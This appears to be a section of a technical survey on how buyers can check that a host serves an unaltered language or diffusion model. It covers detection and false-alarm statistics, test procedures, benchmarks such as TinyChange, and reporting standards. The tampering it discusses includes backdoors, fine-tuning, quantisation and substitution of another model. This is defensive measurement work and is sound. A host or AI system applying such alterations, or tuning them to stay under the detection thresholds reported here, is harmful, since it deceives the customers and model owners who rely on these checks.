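Many hosts offer none of the first four. A checker who has the weights of an open language model can still replay answers at temperature zero or compare distributions. A checker without the weights can compare the host with the owner's original only by using recorded answers. Customers of closed models are in this position, so they depend on the owner.

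Li and colleagues tested their defence on image classifiers. Tahmasivand, Karamat, Ong and their colleagues used language models, as did *DiFR*. None of them tested a diffusion model. Attested hardware should work for diffusion models without changes, since it measures files and programs regardless of what they compute. A memory check could run the text encoder, one denoising step and the image decoder on fixed inputs. A proof of inference would have to cover every run of the denoiser, usually two per step.

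Activation checks could work better for diffusion models than for text models. The host could commit to the latent after every step. The verifier could then pick a few steps at random, ask for the latents before and after each one, and repeat only those steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latent for a 512-by-512 picture takes 32 KB at 16 bits per number. Rounding errors would build up over only one step, so the tolerance could be tight. If the starting noise and any later noise came from an agreed seed, the host also couldn't make the picture with another model and fit the latents to it afterwards.

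## Measuring misses and false alarms before relying on a scheme

A file hash or a proof of inference either passes or fails. Most other checks miss some changes and sometimes report changes that never happened, so a buyer needs to know how often they do each. Published rates are a poor guide, because the altered models, the number of probes (test inputs) and the rule for raising an alarm differ from paper to paper.

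### Why published rates can't be ranked

Researchers test their schemes with very different amounts of tampering. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) tests its method by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to some of the weights. Weights in large networks are often only a few hundredths in size, so this noise would be much larger than the weights themselves. Chauvin and colleagues started their tests of log-probability tracking with noise of 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. A scheme could detect the stronger noise every time and still never detect the weaker noise.

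Papers also count detections differently. According to *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, some repeat an experiment and count how often the check succeeds, while others alter a model once and count how many sensitive inputs get a different answer. Suppose an alteration has a 20% chance of changing each answer, independently of the others. A paper that counts inputs would report 20%, while one that raises an alarm when any of ten answers changes would report 89% for the same model and inputs.

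The choice of alterations matters just as much. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* reports results for six kinds of tampering with image classifiers, and the table shows the percentage of labels that changed under each.

| Alteration | Ordinary pictures | SDBF | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.24 | 21.36 | 0.01 |
| Targeted mislabelling | 0.86 | 18.95 | 18.88 |
| Backdoor | 6.44 | 79.42 | 30.61 |
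| Flipped bits | 2.33 | 48.01 | 0.03 |
| Quantisation | 21.09 | 66.39 | 18.76 |
| Pruning | 11.61 | 62.04 | 9.68 |

SDBF could score 79% in a paper that tested only backdoors and 21% in one that tested only last-layer fine-tuning. The adapted method of He and colleagues did better than ordinary pictures on mislabelling and backdoors but worse on the other four tests.

Rates also depend on what the host returns. A rate measured with log-probabilities doesn't apply to the many hosts that withhold them.

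The definition of an honest host can matter even more. Zhu and colleagues report that their rank-based test consistently detects more than earlier methods for the same number of queries. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, compares adapted versions of that test and of the model equality test with a new one. The simulated host answered 10% of requests with a different model, and each test used 200 requests. Each test also had to pass honest hosts that used various temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. Both older tests had a detection rate of zero, while the new test detected the substitution 33% of the time for a Qwen model and 89% for a Gemma model. The company was evaluating its own method, but the result for the older tests is plausible because a threshold loose enough to pass every honest configuration can also pass a host that substitutes another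 model on a small share of requests.

### The nearest thing to a common benchmark

The 2024 survey called for a benchmark that would measure every scheme's sensitivity under the same conditions. The closest equivalent since then is TinyChange, which Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025 along with log-probability tracking. It makes 58 altered versions of a language model: 10 by full fine-tuning, 10 by LoRA, 22 by pruning and 16 by adding noise. The strength doubles from one version to the next, so fine-tuning runs from 1 training example to 512. In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues extended the scale to 4,096 examples and to noise as small as 2⁻³⁰, about a billionth. They also plotted each method's performance against its cost, which is fairer than comparing methods at whatever number of queries their papers used.

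TinyChange includes no quantisation and no backdoors, although these are two of the main reasons to distrust a host. The outputs of its intact models vary only with the other requests in the batch, so it doesn't measure false alarms from a permitted number format or a new type of processor. It also covers only language models. The nearest equivalent for diffusion models is the set of 13 alterations in *PromptLA*, which also lacks quantisation and backdoors. A buyer or reviewer therefore has to build part of the test.

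### A test procedure

1. **Collect the benign changes.** Take every permitted version and setting from the owner's policy, and run the intact model in each combination that hosts are likely to use.
2. **Make altered models in graded series.** Fine-tune on 1, 4, 16 and more examples, quantise from eight bits down to four, and train adapters and backdoors of different strengths. Include changes so small that the check should fail, because the point where detection drops is the most useful result.
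3. **Separate tuning from testing.** Choose the probes and the threshold with one group of models, fix them, and measure the error rates on another. Versions made from the same adapter or training data belong in the same group. MiSentry, for example, needs a dozen altered classifiers to make its pictures, and testing it on those same classifiers would flatter it.
4. **Run ordinary inputs as a baseline.** Give them the same number of queries and the same decision rule. Sensitive inputs are worth their cost only if they do clearly better.
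5. **Report each result separately.** Give a detection rate for every kind and strength of tampering, and a false-alarm rate for every permitted configuration.

An average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate in one configuration. If an intact model always sets off an alarm in one of 16 permitted configurations and never does in the others, the average is only about 6%, but every check of an intact model on a host that uses that configuration will raise a false alarm. *API-TAIL* avoids this by finding, for each of 16 to 19 configurations, the threshold that an intact model exceeds at most 5% of the time, and then using the highest of these thresholds.

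The method was then tried on 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest. The worst false-alarm rate was 6.9%, slightly above the target, so the configurations didn't quite cover everything honest hosts do. The Qwen developer's own service seems to apply a penalty that discourages the model from reusing words, and the service passed only because the list of configurations included such penalties.

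### How many models and checks are enough

A check that raises no alarms in 100 independent tests of intact models could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, because a check with that rate would raise none with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If n tests produce no alarms, they rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so supporting a claimed rate of at most 1% takes about 300 tests without an alarm. The 2 false alarms in 20 runs reported for *PromptLA* leave more uncertainty, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

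The tests also have to be independent. A hundred checks of one server on one afternoon all use the same processor and software under similar load, so they are weak evidence of how the scheme will perform when any of these changes.

The same arithmetic applies to detection. If a check catches all ten altered models in a test, as ESF nearly did with five prompts, it could still miss about 26% of similar models. Sending more probes to the same ten models hardly helps, because probes tend to succeed or fail together on a given model. With n models and m probes for each, the results are worth about

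nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations, where ρ measures how alike the probes' results are on the same model, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten models, 500 probes each and a ρ of 0.2, the 5,000 results are worth only about 50.

A test can perform quite differently on the next altered model than on the last. In one *API-TAIL* experiment, the company substituted an older Qwen release obtained from two services. The test detected a 10% substitution 69% of the time with one service's answers and never with the other's.

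Two large studies show how the number of models limits the evidence. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* covers 135,000 combinations of picture and altered model for each method, but these come from 270 altered models, with only five for each kind of tampering on a given classifier and dataset. Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on each of 290 altered language models, all made from only five originals. When they accounted for this, the 95% interval for log-probability tracking's area under the ROC curve ran from 0.864 to 0.958. Asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, with an interval from 0.802 to 0.944. These intervals overlap too much to show which method detects more overall. The methods differ much more clearly in cost. A year of hourly algebra tests would cost $332, more than 2,000 times as much as log-probability tracking.

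### How often an alarm is real

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose an owner checks a host every day, tampering affects one check a year, and the scheme detects tampering 99% of the time. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the other 364 checks produce an average of 3.64 false alarms a year, so only 0.99 / (0.99 + 3.64), or about 21%, of the alarms are real.

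| Schedule | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1% | 3.6 | 21% |
| Daily | 0.1% | 0.36 | 73% |
| Hourly | 1% | 88 | 1% |
| Daily, with a second check after each alarm | 1% for each check | 0.04 | 96% |

The last row assumes that the two checks fail independently and that the tampering lasts long enough for both. A second check can remove alarms caused by random sampling with little extra work. It won't help if the host has moved to a new processor, because the second check will fail for the same reason as the first. In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days, which has the same limitation.

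One incident a year may be a reasonable guess for changes of any kind. Log-probability tracking found suspected changes at a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, though many may have been ordinary updates. If only one change in ten were tampering, about 2% of the alarms from the daily check would come from tampering. Hosts could announce their updates so that the owner can discount the alarms those updates cause.

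### Measuring the size of a change

A graded series of changes needs a measure of their size. Distance in weight space, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights, works within one series, such as increasing amounts of the same noise, but is misleading when comparing different kinds of change.

Suppose two tamperers each edit a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, moving it a distance of 1 from the original. One adds a rank-1 LoRA update, and the other adds uniform noise centred on zero. For an input vector of Euclidean length 64, the noise shifts the layer's output by a length of about 1, whatever the input's direction. The LoRA update shifts it by anything from 0, when the input is at right angles to the update's chosen direction, to 64, when the input points in that direction. Averaged over random inputs, the two edits have the same mean squared effect.

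How far the weights have moved is also a poor guide to how much training a model has had. When Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. Reordering the neurons moves the weights much further without changing the model's outputs.

Even calculating the distance can cause confusion. *PromptLA* gives 110 for its weakest noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The denoiser has about 860 million weights, and uniform noise between 0 and 0.001 should move them a total distance of only about 17. The larger figure may come from adding up separate distances for each tensor. The paper concludes that there is no convincing common measure, and that distances between decision boundaries don't provide one.

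A better measure would compare behaviour on ordinary inputs. For classifiers, the owner could measure the share of ordinary pictures whose labels change. For language models, an owner with both sets of weights could compute the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions on a fixed collection of texts. The smaller this divergence, the more sampled tokens a check with ordinary prompts needs. At 0.01 per token, even the best possible test needs several hundred. For diffusion models, the owner could give both denoisers the same noisy latents and prompts and compare their predictions. If the text encoder or decoder might also have changed, the owner could instead compare finished pictures made from the same seeds.

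Changes in ordinary behaviour don't fully measure harm. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, quantisation changed more than three times as many ordinary labels as backdoors did, though most owners would consider the backdoors worse. A test report should therefore also include how often the alteration achieves its purpose, such as the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen answer.

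### What a test report should state

| Item | Language model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Weights, activations and stored attention keys and values | Each of the three networks |
| Serving software | Program, version, processor type and batching | The same, and where the starting noise comes from |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-K, top-P and repetition penalties | Sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and control of the seed |
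| Pipeline components | Tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and adapters | Text encoder, denoiser, decoder, adapters and filters |
| Query cost | Requests and tokens per check, and any need for log-probabilities | Pictures per check, including the number needed to pass an intact model |
| Time to renew the check | Finding prompts, recording answers and resetting the threshold | Finding prompts, making reference pictures and resetting the threshold |

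The serving details belong in the report because they change the measurements. For example, Cai and colleagues note that when a host hides its temperature, a low benchmark score could come from a high temperature or a different model.

Every authorised update to the weights can make a check's recorded answers out of date, so a scheme's practicality can depend on how long the check takes to renew. Papers seldom report this time. B3IT is quick to renew. On most commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find suitable prompts, and setting up the check cost about half a cent per endpoint. With ESF's 102-hour search, an owner who updated a 7-billion-parameter model every week would spend more than half of each week searching.

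*PromptLA* uses 50 prompts, so two sets of 50 reference pictures per prompt would require 5,000 pictures. Generating them on the hardware used in its tests would take about 7 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 83 hours for FLUX.1. It makes sense to prepare the new check before releasing the update, because the owner has to suspend checking or accept false alarms until the check is ready.
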